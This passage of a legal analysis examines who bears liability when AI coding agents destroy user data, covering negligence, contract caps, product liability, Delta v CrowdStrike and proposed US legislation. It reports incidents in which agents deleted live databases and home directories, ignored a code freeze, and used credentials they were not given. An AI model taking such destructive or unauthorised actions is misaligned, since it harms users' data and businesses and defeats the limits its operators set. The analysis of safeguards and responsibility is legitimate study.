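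British consumers are better protected. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and the trader could have prevented the damage with reasonable care, section 46 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires the trader to repair the damage or pay appropriate compensation. A term that limits this liability binds the consumer only if it is fair, and a foreign choice of law does not remove the protection when the contract is closely connected with the UK. A British consumer who lost a personal home directory, as Shumer did, could therefore have a claim. People who use the agent mainly for work, such as a shopkeeper running a business, are not consumers under the Act and would not have this claim.

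### Germany's stricter approach

German law restricts standard terms even in contracts between businesses. A supplier generally cannot use them to limit liability for gross negligence, and it cannot use them to undermine the duties on which the contract depends. For ordinary breaches of those duties, it can usually limit damages, but only to foreseeable losses typical of the contract. European Union product liability law separately prohibits some exclusions of liability.

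Overreaching also has harsher consequences in Germany. A German court strikes out an invalid clause instead of narrowing it to the widest version the law would allow, and then applies the ordinary rules of liability, which contain no cap. A phrase such as "to the fullest extent permitted by law", which begins Anysphere's cap, will generally not save the clause. A flat 12-month cap with no exception for gross negligence could therefore fail even against a claim for ordinary carelessness. The invented business could then seek its full loss, reduced if it had kept no backup. As in Britain, a business that validly accepted Texas law in a cross-border contract may lose this protection, while consumers generally keep it.

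### Who gains most

Consumers have the most dependable protection, especially in Britain and Germany, but they often lose family photographs or personal files, which a court would consider worth little money. Large firms that negotiated their contracts have the least protection, because courts tend to enforce the terms they agreed to. These firms' best chance of recovering more is to negotiate for it before they sign.

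Small businesses on standard terms have the most money to gain from challenging them, because their liability caps are low and their losses can be large. They also face the most uncertainty, and the cost of a lawsuit may deter them. Suppose the business in our example has a one-in-three chance of winning $200,000 and would spend $80,000 on lawyers. Its expected recovery is about $67,000, so suing isn't worthwhile if it has to pay its own legal fees. If a win also covers those fees, as it can under the Texas act, the expected recovery rises to about $93,000, so suing is worthwhile.

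## Can the loss be recovered in negligence?

Where its contract does not help, the business could sue the model provider in negligence and, in California, could recover more than the liability cap allows if the vendor was grossly negligent. But the business's loss is almost entirely financial, and the economic loss rule usually bars recovery in negligence for financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property.

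One reason for the rule is that financial harm spreads widely. A worker who cuts a cable may close hundreds of businesses, whose suppliers and customers also lose money. In 1931 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The other reason is that buyers and sellers can divide financial risks in their contracts. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court refused tort damages to companies that had chartered ships with faulty turbines. The turbines had damaged only themselves, so the companies' complaint was that they had not got what they paid for. The second reason has some force for a $40 subscription, because the vendor sets that price on the assumption that it will not pay $200,000 claims. It has less force if the customer could not have bought better protection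 at any price.

Most states make exceptions for fraud and for duties that exist independently of the contract. In *Chapman Custom Homes v. Dallas Plumbing* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court allowed a negligence claim over plumbing work that had flooded a house, because a plumber must avoid damaging the rest of the house whatever the contract says. An agent that deletes a live database while fixing a login page has done something similar. The same court was stricter about purely financial loss in *LAN/STV v. Martin K. Eby* (2014). A builder could not sue an architect over faulty plans, even though the two had no contract, because the builder could have protected itself in its contract with the project's owner. A model provider would likewise argue that the business could have protected itself in its contract with the tool vendor.

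California sometimes allows a claim for lost profits when the parties have a "special relationship". In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a contractor whose slow work on its premises had kept customers away, even though the restaurant's landlord had hired the contractor. Unlike that contractor, a company that supplies the same model to millions of users does not know exactly whose business it is disrupting.

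### Is a deleted database damaged property?

The business has a much stronger claim if the database counts as its property, because a claimant can recover financial loss that follows from property damage. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut the power to a factory, which ruined the metal in its furnace. The owner recovered £368 for the metal and £400 in lost profit on it, but not the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches during the power cut, because that loss didn't result from the damage to the metal. In *Armstead v Royal & Sun Alliance* (2024), the UK Supreme Court added that recoverable loss can include a debt the victim owes someone else under a contract as a result of the damage. The business could therefore claim the $20,000 restoration bill, the $90,000 in missed revenue and the $90,000 it owes its customers. If the database isn't property,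 it would probably recover none of these.

American courts have no settled answer. New York's highest court came closest to treating data as property in *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2007). Louis Thyroff, an insurance agent, leased a computer system from Nationwide and kept customer records and personal emails on it. Nationwide ended the relationship, took back the system and cut off his access. The court held that Thyroff could sue for conversion, the tort of taking control of someone else's property, because the records were no different in substance from printed documents.

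*Thyroff* helps the business only by analogy. The court limited its ruling to the kind of records in that case. The claim was also for conversion, which requires a deliberate exercise of control, and no vendor sets out to take or destroy a customer's database. The business would argue that if records count as property when someone takes them, erasing them is property damage.

The vendor could cite *Transport Corporation of America v. IBM* (1994), in which a trucking company lost data when a disk drive failed. A federal appeals court, applying Minnesota law, held that the economic loss rule barred the tort claims. But the buyer of a disk drive relies on it to store data, while a coding agent and the database it deletes come from different suppliers. The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Saratoga Fishing v. Martinac* (1997), a shipping case, when it held that equipment a user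 had added to a boat was separate from the boat itself. The business therefore has a reasonable argument that its database is "other property", if the court accepts that data is property. American insurers and their customers have also disputed whether data is property under policies that cover property damage.

English law is less favourable. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal refused to treat a database as something a person can possess. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has since confirmed that a thing can be personal property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim such as a debt. The act does not list what belongs in this new category, but *Clearer guidance needed on AI harms* gives crypto tokens as an example. The Law Commission, whose work led to the act, thought ordinary digital files probably do not belong in it, because one person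 can copy a file without depriving another of it. Even if a court disagreed, it would still have to decide whether deleting a file counts as damage in negligence.

A claimant could instead argue that the agent damaged the disk. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), the Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage because altering files had changed the magnetic particles on the disks. Parliament has since excluded most changes to data from that offence, but the court's reasoning about physical change could still persuade a judge in a civil case.

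German courts already reason in this way. Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code protects property but not wealth in general, and section 90 limits "things" to physical objects. In 1995 the higher regional court in Karlsruhe nevertheless treated the loss of stored data as damage to the owner's disk. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered how to measure damages after a twelve-year-old destroyed an engineering firm's data while trying to install a game on its computer.

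The disk argument works for someone like Shumer, who owned the Mac, but not for the business in the invented case, because the host owns the disks that held the business's database. The law may therefore protect holiday photographs on a person's own laptop better than a company's customer database in the cloud. Some German scholars would give the holder of data a separate protected right, but the courts have not settled the point.

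### Delta v CrowdStrike

The closest case on software that disabled a customer's systems is Delta Air Lines' suit against the security company CrowdStrike, which does not involve AI. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers (The Star, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). Delta put its loss at $550 million, less $50 million it saved on fuel, according to the Reuters reporter Stempel. Delta alleged in its complaint that CrowdStrike had skipped even the most basic tests and had not released the update in stages (Delta Air Lines, 2024).

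On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia let Delta pursue its gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike. Delta had alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, and CrowdStrike's president had said publicly that the company did something "horribly wrong". Georgia defines gross negligence as the lack of even slight care, which is easier to prove than the near-intentional wrongdoing New York requires.

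Ellerbe also allowed a claim of computer trespass. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch in Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta said that it had chosen not to receive automatic updates, so CrowdStrike had entered its computers without permission. ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* reports CrowdStrike's reply that its subscription agreement authorised the access. This claim would be hard to make after most agent deletions, because the user gave the agent its access. Lemkin's code freeze resembles Delta's refusal of updates, but trespass requires the defendant to know that the access is unauthorised, and nobody at Replit chose to enter Lemkin's database in the way that CrowdStrike's staff chose to send the update.

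The ruling was less helpful to Delta on damages. NBC Philadelphia reports that CrowdStrike had invoked Georgia's economic loss rule and the liability cap in the companies' contract. Delta argued that applying the rule would defeat the companies' intent. Ellerbe disagreed and described both as "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have contracted out of the rule, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. A small business that clicked to accept standard terms could argue it had no such opportunity.

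Fortune (2024) reports that when Delta was threatening to sue, a lawyer for CrowdStrike put the company's liability below $10 million, or 2 percent of Delta's net loss. Delta could recover more if it proves gross negligence and persuades the court that the cap does not apply. The case has not reached trial. In its securities filing for the quarter that ended in April 2026, CrowdStrike reported that the two sides were still exchanging evidence. It had also offered settlements to some other customers, in amounts it called immaterial.

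Delta's best allegation is harder to make about a coding agent. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers reliably, so one test would have revealed the fault. An agent may handle the same task safely thousands of times and then delete something. If it does so once in 10,000 sessions, a single test will almost certainly miss the problem. Testers would need about 30,000 sessions without a deletion to be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than that. A claimant would therefore have to show that the company ran too few tests or ignored the results.

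### What does reasonable care require?

Negligence law compares each party with a reasonable person in the same position. Common industry practice is relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, although few tugs then carried them. Ryan Calo told Axios that claimants would have to prove carelessness in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while the norms for AI safety are still forming.

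The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is again the source to consult for English law. The taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Whittaker notes that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Mishcon de Reya find the position in the final version largely unchanged from the January draft, apart from additions such as a section on victims who are partly to blame.

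**The developer.** A careful business would give the agent a token that works only on a test system, keep the credentials for its live database where the agent can't read them, and store a backup that no credential within the agent's reach can delete. A copy in the same hosting account doesn't meet that last requirement. Separate systems prevent the deletion, while a backup only reduces the loss, so a business with no backup may be blameless for the outage but partly responsible for how long it lasted.

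The taskforce expects more of professionals than of other users. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, it considers professionals likely to be negligent if they fail to check whether a system suits the task or to oversee its output. A freelance programmer who runs an agent unattended on a client's live system would fit that description. Courts are less likely to find a non-commercial user negligent, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026).

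The tool vendor chooses the default settings and decides which commands need approval. People who see hundreds of prompts a day stop reading them, so asking about every command is not necessarily the careful choice. A better design would let harmless commands run and require confirmation only for the few irreversible ones, in a prompt that names the live system.

Under the taskforce's approach, the maker of a narrowly targeted application may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for users to detect and harmful. A coding agent is narrower than a general chatbot, but it can run almost any command, so a vendor could argue that it is not narrowly targeted. The taskforce also thinks that a company that issues updates to address known risks is more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman call this somewhat surprising, since it could discourage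 repairs. They expect the incentive to make repairs to be stronger, because leaving a known fault unfixed makes both an accident and a finding of carelessness more likely.

**The model provider.** The taskforce's leniency towards makers of general-purpose models would protect a provider whose model ends up in an unexpected product, but it would do little for one that trains a model to write code, tests it for accidental deletion and sells it for coding. Such a provider should measure how often the model destroys data, compare that rate with the previous model's, and tell tool vendors the results so they can adjust their safeguards. Delaying a release is the most burdensome precaution, and a court would probably require it only if less burdensome ones, such as cautionary prompts or a check in the tool, could not control the problem.

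Despite its confidence in existing law, the taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous agents unless tort law develops further, according to A&O Shearman.

A host can't investigate every deletion request, but it can offer tokens restricted to particular operations, explain clearly what each token can do, and make deletions reversible for a while. A host that already delays deletions made through its website would find it hard to argue that a delay was unknown or impractical for requests made by programs.

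### What a 48-hour delay is worth

American courts sometimes assess negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent for omitting a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose a host is deciding whether to keep every deleted volume for 48 hours. If the average volume holds 100 gigabytes and storage costs 15 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping it for two days costs about $1. Building the feature might add 50 cents per deletion, so B is $1.50. Suppose also that one deletion in 10,000 is a mistake the customer notices within 48 hours, and that a quick recovery prevents $180,000 of the invented business's $200,000 loss. Then P × L is $18, twelve times B. Over 100,000 deletions, the host would spend $150,000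 to save its customers $1.8 million.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, all of which are invented:

| Chance that a deletion is a mistake | Average loss avoided | P × L | Is a $1.50 precaution worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $180,000 | $18.00 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $180,000 | $0.18 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $0.50 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $5.00 | Yes |

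The host would argue that the average loss is small, because most volumes that customers delete by mistake are probably worth far less than this one. It would add that some customers need data deleted immediately for privacy reasons. The business could answer that the host need only delay the deletion of volumes connected to live services, where the losses are larger. The case for a delay also grows stronger over time, because coding agents raise the probability of a mistaken deletion (P) while the burden of the delay (B) stays the same.

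Railway adopted such a delay after the PocketOS deletion. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use that later safety improvement to prove negligence. The claimant can use it to show that the delay was feasible, but only if the defendant disputes that.

Hand devised the formula to judge the victim's conduct. The barge in *Carroll Towing* had broken loose and sunk while its owner had nobody on board, so the court reduced the owner's damages. The same test applies to the business's missing backup. If an independent backup costs $120 a year, and the business has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a deletion in which a backup would save $180,000, then P × L is $180, which is more than the backup costs, so the business was careless too.

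### Warnings, foreseeability and proof of cause

A defendant is liable only for harm of a kind it could reasonably foresee, though it need not foresee the exact sequence of events. The warnings that Cursor and OpenAI published largely establish that they could foresee this kind of harm.

A company can use the same warnings to argue that the user accepted the risk, but they are weaker evidence for that. Publishing a warning is enough to prove what the company knew, but to prove that a user assumed the risk, the company must normally show that this user understood it and chose to go ahead. A warning in a settings window that the user had to click past would therefore help the company more than OpenAI's system card. Many American states now treat an unreasonable decision to take a known risk as a form of comparative fault, which reduces the damages but does not end the claim. The taskforce likewise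 suggests that an English court could reduce damages if a user ignored instructions or warnings, or failed to step in when errors first appeared.

The claimant must also prove that the carelessness caused the loss. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's breach. In a case like PocketOS, breaches by several parties may meet this test, because a narrower token, a confirmation prompt or a delayed deletion could each have saved the data. A loss can have more than one legal cause, so each party could be liable.

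Proof is harder when the safeguard would only have made the deletion less likely. A&O Shearman report that the taskforce sees a role for simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. Suppose an expert replays the session 1,000 times without a cautionary prompt and 1,000 times with one, and the agent deletes the database 30 times without the prompt and twice with it. The prompt would have prevented 28 of the 30 deletions, or 93 percent, so it would probably have prevented this one. As a rough rule, the lack of a safeguard probably caused the loss if the safeguard would have cut the risk by more than half.

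That arithmetic weakens the case of a claimant who blames OpenAI for replacing GPT-5.5 with Sol. If the overwrite scores mean that failures rose from 12 to 17 in every 100 trials, the older model would have avoided only 5 of the 17 failures, or 29 percent. The claimant would do better to argue that OpenAI should have added a safeguard to Sol.

If a company has kept no logs, an English court can draw inferences against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Mishcon de Reya add that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why AI cases could not use the "material contribution" test, under which several careless parties can be liable even if no single party's carelessness was necessary or sufficient to cause the harm. The test might help if agents from different vendors had gradually corrupted the same database, but it adds little when one command deleted everything.

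### Does choosing full access break the chain?

A later event can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the loss. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's view that misuse by an independent bad actor breaks it. A customer's decision to turn on full access is different, because the vendor built the setting, offered it to customers and knew they would use it. The customer also makes that decision before the agent's mistake, so it is more naturally a contributing cause than an intervening one.

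In English law, a claimant's own conduct can break the chain of causation, but only if it is seriously unreasonable. In *McKew v Holland* (1969), a man whose injured leg sometimes gave way tried to descend a steep staircase without a handrail or help, and could not recover damages for his fall. In *Spencer v Wincanton* (2009), a man who had lost a leg after an accident at work fell while filling a car without using his artificial leg or sticks. The court kept the employer liable but reduced the damages by a third. Most users who give an agent full access resemble the claimant in *Spencer*. A user would be closer to the claimant in *McKew* after watching the agent delete one database by mistake and then letting it work unsupervised on another.

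### Dividing the $200,000

Suppose the business gets past the economic loss rule and no contract limits its claim. It had left an account-wide token where the agent could read it, switched on full access and kept no independent backup. The vendor let an irreversible command run without confirmation, the host deleted the volume immediately, and the model provider released a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions. A jury might divide the blame like this:

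| Party | Share of blame | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 40% | $80,000 |
| Tool vendor | 30% | $60,000 |
| Host | 20% | $40,000 |
| Model provider | 10% | $20,000 |

The business would be entitled to $120,000, but whom it can collect from depends on state law. In California, defendants are jointly liable for financial loss, so the business could collect the full $120,000 from the host, which would then have to recover the others' shares from them. In Texas, a defendant generally pays only its own share unless it bears more than half the blame, so if the vendor went bankrupt, the business would lose the vendor's $60,000 share.

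The business's own share of the blame matters even more. Suppose the jury put 55 percent of the blame on the business because it had also ignored a warning from the tool. Courts in California and New York would still award the remaining 45 percent, or $90,000. A Texas court would award nothing, because Texas bars claimants who are more than half to blame, though at exactly 50 percent the business would recover $100,000. Maryland and Virginia still generally bar a negligence claim if the victim was at fault at all, so the business would recover nothing there even at 40 percent.

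Georgia law denies damages to claimants who are at least half to blame for their loss. CrowdStrike therefore has a strong reason to stress that other airlines recovered from the outage faster than Delta. ASIS International notes that CrowdStrike and Microsoft both made this criticism.

English courts have no such threshold and reduce damages by whatever they consider fair. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) says that defendants there are jointly liable for the same damage, and a defendant who pays can claim a contribution from the others under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. It notes that the taskforce's final statement also discusses the Act.

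A liability cap can distort this division. Under the 1978 act, a defendant whose contract with the victim limits its liability need not contribute more than that limit. Suppose an English court held all three companies liable and upheld the vendor's $480 cap, while the host had no cap. The business could collect its $120,000 from the model provider, which could then recover $40,000 from the host but only $480 from the vendor. The provider would bear $79,520 of the loss despite being only 10 percent to blame, so it would have a strong incentive to argue that it owed the business no duty of care.

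## Is a coding agent a defective product under US law?

A business that cannot prove carelessness may still have a strict product liability claim. Strict liability also applies to a model provider that has no contract with the business. The business must show that the agent is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect damaged something other than the agent. No American court is known to have decided any of these points for a coding agent.

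### Product or service?

Most states draw on two summaries of the law by the American Law Institute. The older one, the Restatement (Second) of Torts, gives examples of products, such as a car and a water heater, but no definition. Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts on products liability defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property, but services do not.

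Courts also distinguish an object from the ideas in it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. But it accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

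A coding agent is more like the chart than the encyclopedia, because a delete command takes effect on a server whether or not anyone reads it. The vendor's better argument is that it sells a service, which it would also argue under the Uniform Commercial Code. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) finds that argument particularly strong when the maker runs the system itself and charges for the output, but still concludes that courts will probably classify AI agents as products. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) treats that outcome as less certain, because courts have typically treated software as a service. A claimant could improve the odds by blaming the tool rather than the model, because the customer often downloads the tool and a missing confirmation prompt is a flaw in that program.

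### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading decision on AI comes from a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III. In April 2023, when he was 14, he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. According to the lawsuit, he became addicted to the app and attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

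In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for those arising from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained about what the chatbots said and about design choices: the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway drew on a Florida case in which the court had treated Lyft's app as a product. A pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver had alleged that the app distracted the driver.

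Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) says the ruling treated Character Technologies' language model as a product, but Conway's narrower wording refers to the app. That wording helps a claimant who blames a coding agent's permission settings more than one who blames the model's judgement.

*Garcia* is also weak authority. Conway was applying Florida law and had to assume that the allegations were true, and her ruling does not bind other courts. No appeals court reviewed it, because she refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the parties then agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that they reached the agreement in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or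 reopen the case for good cause. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the companies agreed in principle to settle several similar suits.

Later cases have not settled the question. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California grouped suits against OpenAI for joint handling without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In March a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive features, but the court would not extend product liability to those features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide, but the dispute was about a parallel state case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT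 Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has since filed a motion in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product.

Nearly all of this litigation concerns injury to people. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports one such suit, which reached federal court in California in November. Judges may be less willing to call an AI system a product when a company has lost its customer records than when a child has died.

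### Design defects

Under the Restatement (Third), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and omitting it left the product not reasonably safe. Courts apply a risk-utility test, which weighs the safety gained against the cost and any loss of usefulness. Texas requires the claimant to prove that a safer, feasible alternative existed and would not have substantially impaired the product's usefulness. California law is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

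The most obvious alternative is to require confirmation before an irreversible deletion. Suppose the average subscriber's agent proposes ten such commands a year on live systems, and reading each prompt takes 50 cents' worth of a programmer's time, for a total of $5 a year. Suppose also that without the prompts, one subscriber in 10,000 loses $200,000 each year to such a deletion, and that people would catch three quarters of these mistakes. The prompts would then save an average of $15 per subscriber a year, three times what they cost. Asking about every command would fail the same test, because 5,000 prompts a year would cost $2,500, far more than the $20 average loss they could prevent.

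The vendor could answer that a tool must detect a dangerous command before it can prompt the user about it, and that detection is harder with a web request like the one in the PocketOS case. The claimant would need an expert to show that a filter could catch such requests without constantly interrupting harmless work.

A sandbox that is on by default is clearly feasible, because vendors already offer one. But users such as Shumer chose full access, which weakens their claim. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), New York's highest court considered a school bus sold without an optional reversing alarm. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for omitting an optional safety device if the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses and the buyer knew the product well, knew the device was available and could weigh the risks. A professional programmer who switches off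 the sandbox resembles that buyer, particularly since full access is reasonably safe on an isolated machine. A hobbyist who does not understand the setting has a better claim.

Shumer could instead argue that Codex should have checked the target of a deletion command even with full access on, as it reportedly now does. The federal rule that keeps evidence of later safety improvements out of negligence cases also applies to product defect claims. California state courts are more open to this evidence because the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that California's equivalent rule does not apply to strict liability claims.

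A tool could also block the agent from using credentials that the user did not supply for the task. This would sometimes block legitimate work, because agents often need keys from configuration files to run tests. The tool also may not recognise every key. But it could ask the user for permission the first time the agent tries to use a new one. One question per key is a small burden, so a claimant in PocketOS's position has a good argument for this design.

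None of the three alternatives would have prevented every loss:

| Alternative design | PocketOS | Shumer's home directory | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before irreversible commands | Yes, if the tool recognised the request and the user refused it | Yes, if the prompt showed the real folder and Shumer refused | Perhaps, if the prompt named the live system |
| Sandbox on by default | Only if it blocked requests to Railway | No, because Shumer chose full access | Only by blocking access to Amazon, which the task required |
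| No credentials the user did not supply | Yes | No, because the deletion needed none | No, because Grigorev supplied the access |

### Does a warning reach the person at risk?

A well-designed product can still be defective if it lacks a reasonable warning. People can use Codex without seeing OpenAI's system card, and even a notice beside the full-access switch would not reach a colleague who later uses the same machine, or the customers whose records the agent could delete. A warning that the agent "can permanently delete files outside this project" is also much more informative than one that it "can make mistakes".

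The claimant must also show that a better warning would have changed what happened. In *Garcia*, Conway noted that a person who fails to read a warning label generally cannot blame the harm on an inadequate warning, and neither can a person who already knew the risk. A user who clicked through a settings notice without reading it could lose for that reason. Some courts make an exception when the claimant argues that the warning was too easy to miss. In *Johnson v. Johnson Chemical* (1992), a New York appeals court let a woman sue over an insecticide fogger that exploded, even though she had not read its label. That exception would help a customer who never saw the system card, but they would still have to explain what they would have done differently, such as keeping the sandbox on or making a backup.

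Under the Restatement (Third), a vendor cannot substitute warnings for a reasonably safe design. If a confirmation prompt would have prevented the deletion with little added burden, a notice in the settings does not excuse the vendor for omitting the prompt.

A model provider that sells through another company's tool may never communicate with the user. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning a knowledgeable intermediary, if it actually and reasonably relies on the intermediary to pass the warning on. A provider that gave Cursor clear figures on accidental deletion might satisfy this rule, but it would have a weaker defence if it had only published a report.

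### Manufacturing defects

A manufacturing defect exists when a product departs from its intended design, like a cracked bottle in an otherwise sound batch. The seller is liable however careful it was, and the claimant doesn't have to propose a better design. Design and warning claims usually depend on what was reasonable, so they resemble negligence, even though courts often call them strict liability.

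The manufacturing defect category suits AI models badly. Every customer who uses a given version normally gets the same model, including the customer whose database it deletes. A damaged copy of the model loaded onto a server would be a true manufacturing defect, but none of the known deletions involved one. A claimant might argue that the intended design was a model that obeys its user, so any model that does not has departed from that design. If courts accepted this argument, almost any serious error could count as a manufacturing defect, and there would be no point in distinguishing manufacturing defects from design defects.

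Herbosch concedes that the distinction does not fit AI well but argues that inadequate training data should count as a manufacturing defect. This would help claimants considerably, because a provider could no longer defend itself by showing that it chose its data with reasonable care. The analogy with a faulty raw material is appealing if corrupted examples entered the data unnoticed. It is weaker if the provider deliberately chose examples that reward an agent for finishing tasks regardless of the harm, because that is a design decision. In either case, the claimant would need to show that the data caused the deletion, and the provider holds most of the evidence.

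Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) avoids some of these problems. A court can infer a defect without identifying it if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. Lemkin's case, in which an agent wiped a database during a code freeze, is a good candidate. The inference would be hard to draw in the DataTalks.Club case because Grigorev supplied the file that directed the agent to the live system.

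### When is a model provider liable as the maker of a component?

A company that sells both the model and the tool, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, makes the finished product. If another company sells the tool, the model is a component. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third), the model's supplier is then liable if the model itself was defective and the defect caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the model into the tool and the integration created the defect that caused the harm.

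*Garcia* shows how much the supplier's role matters. The complaint alleged that Google had built the model underlying Character.AI, contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and provided computing power that the app could not run without. Conway held that these allegations were enough for the claim to proceed. She said Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. She contrasted an earlier case in which designing car seats with the carmaker did not amount to substantial participation.

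Bloomberg Government predicts that cloud companies and makers of foundation models could face claims on this basis. The car seat case suggests a narrower reading, because most suppliers cooperate with their customers to some extent. A provider that gives a tool vendor standard access to a model has probably not participated in the integration. It might have participated if it trained a version of the model for that vendor's product or helped decide which commands run without approval.

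Liability also depends on where the defect lies. If the model tends to search for credentials and use them without permission, the model itself may be a defective component, and its provider could be liable regardless of its role in building the tool. If the model behaves acceptably behind a confirmation prompt and the vendor left the prompt out, the defect lies in the integration. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic would argue that the defect was in the integration, while Cursor would point to the model's behavior.

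### Is the user's database "other property"?

Strict liability does not cover harm a product does only to itself. If an agent corrupts its own settings and stops working, the customer must rely on the contract. Product liability also excludes purely economic loss, and does so more consistently than negligence law does, as Herbosch notes.

The database in the invented case is plainly separate from the agent, but Lemkin's case is harder. Replit supplied the agent, the hosting and, through the agent, the application, so it could argue that these were a single product that had damaged only itself. Lemkin could reply that records loaded into the application were a later addition, like the equipment added to the boat in *Saratoga Fishing*.

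A claimant suing the model provider could also cite *Jimenez v. Superior Court* (2002), in which the California Supreme Court held that the makers of defective windows could be strictly liable for damage to other parts of the houses that contained them. By analogy, damage a model causes to other parts of the same finished product could count as damage to other property.

As in negligence, the claim still depends on whether a court treats data as property at all.

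Businesses can generally bring these claims, but some courts restrict them between commercial parties. In *Kaiser Steel v. Westinghouse* (1976), a California appeals court refused to apply strict liability between companies that had roughly equal bargaining power and had negotiated the product's specifications and who would bear the risk of defects. Those conditions are not met when a business clicks to accept a $40 subscription without negotiating the specifications or the risk.

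The vendor's liability cap is a greater obstacle. Under the Restatement (Third), sellers cannot use contract terms to defeat product claims for injury to people, but this rule does not cover property damage. The vendor could therefore argue that its $480 cap applies even if the agent was defective. The plaintiff could recover more from a model provider that is not a party to that contract.

### What the AI LEAD Act would change

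The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle several of these questions. It defines an AI system as a product. It also counts financial injury as harm, so a claimant would no longer need to prove that data is property. It defines a "developer" as a company that designs, produces or owns an AI system, which would include both the tool vendor and the model provider. Developers could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if they had no contract with the claimant.

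Under the bill, claimants alleging a design defect would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill's definition of design covers unexpected behaviour and the choice of training data, which conflicts with Herbosch's proposal to treat poor data as a manufacturing defect. The bill would also make terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, so a $480 cap on a $200,000 loss would be easy to challenge.

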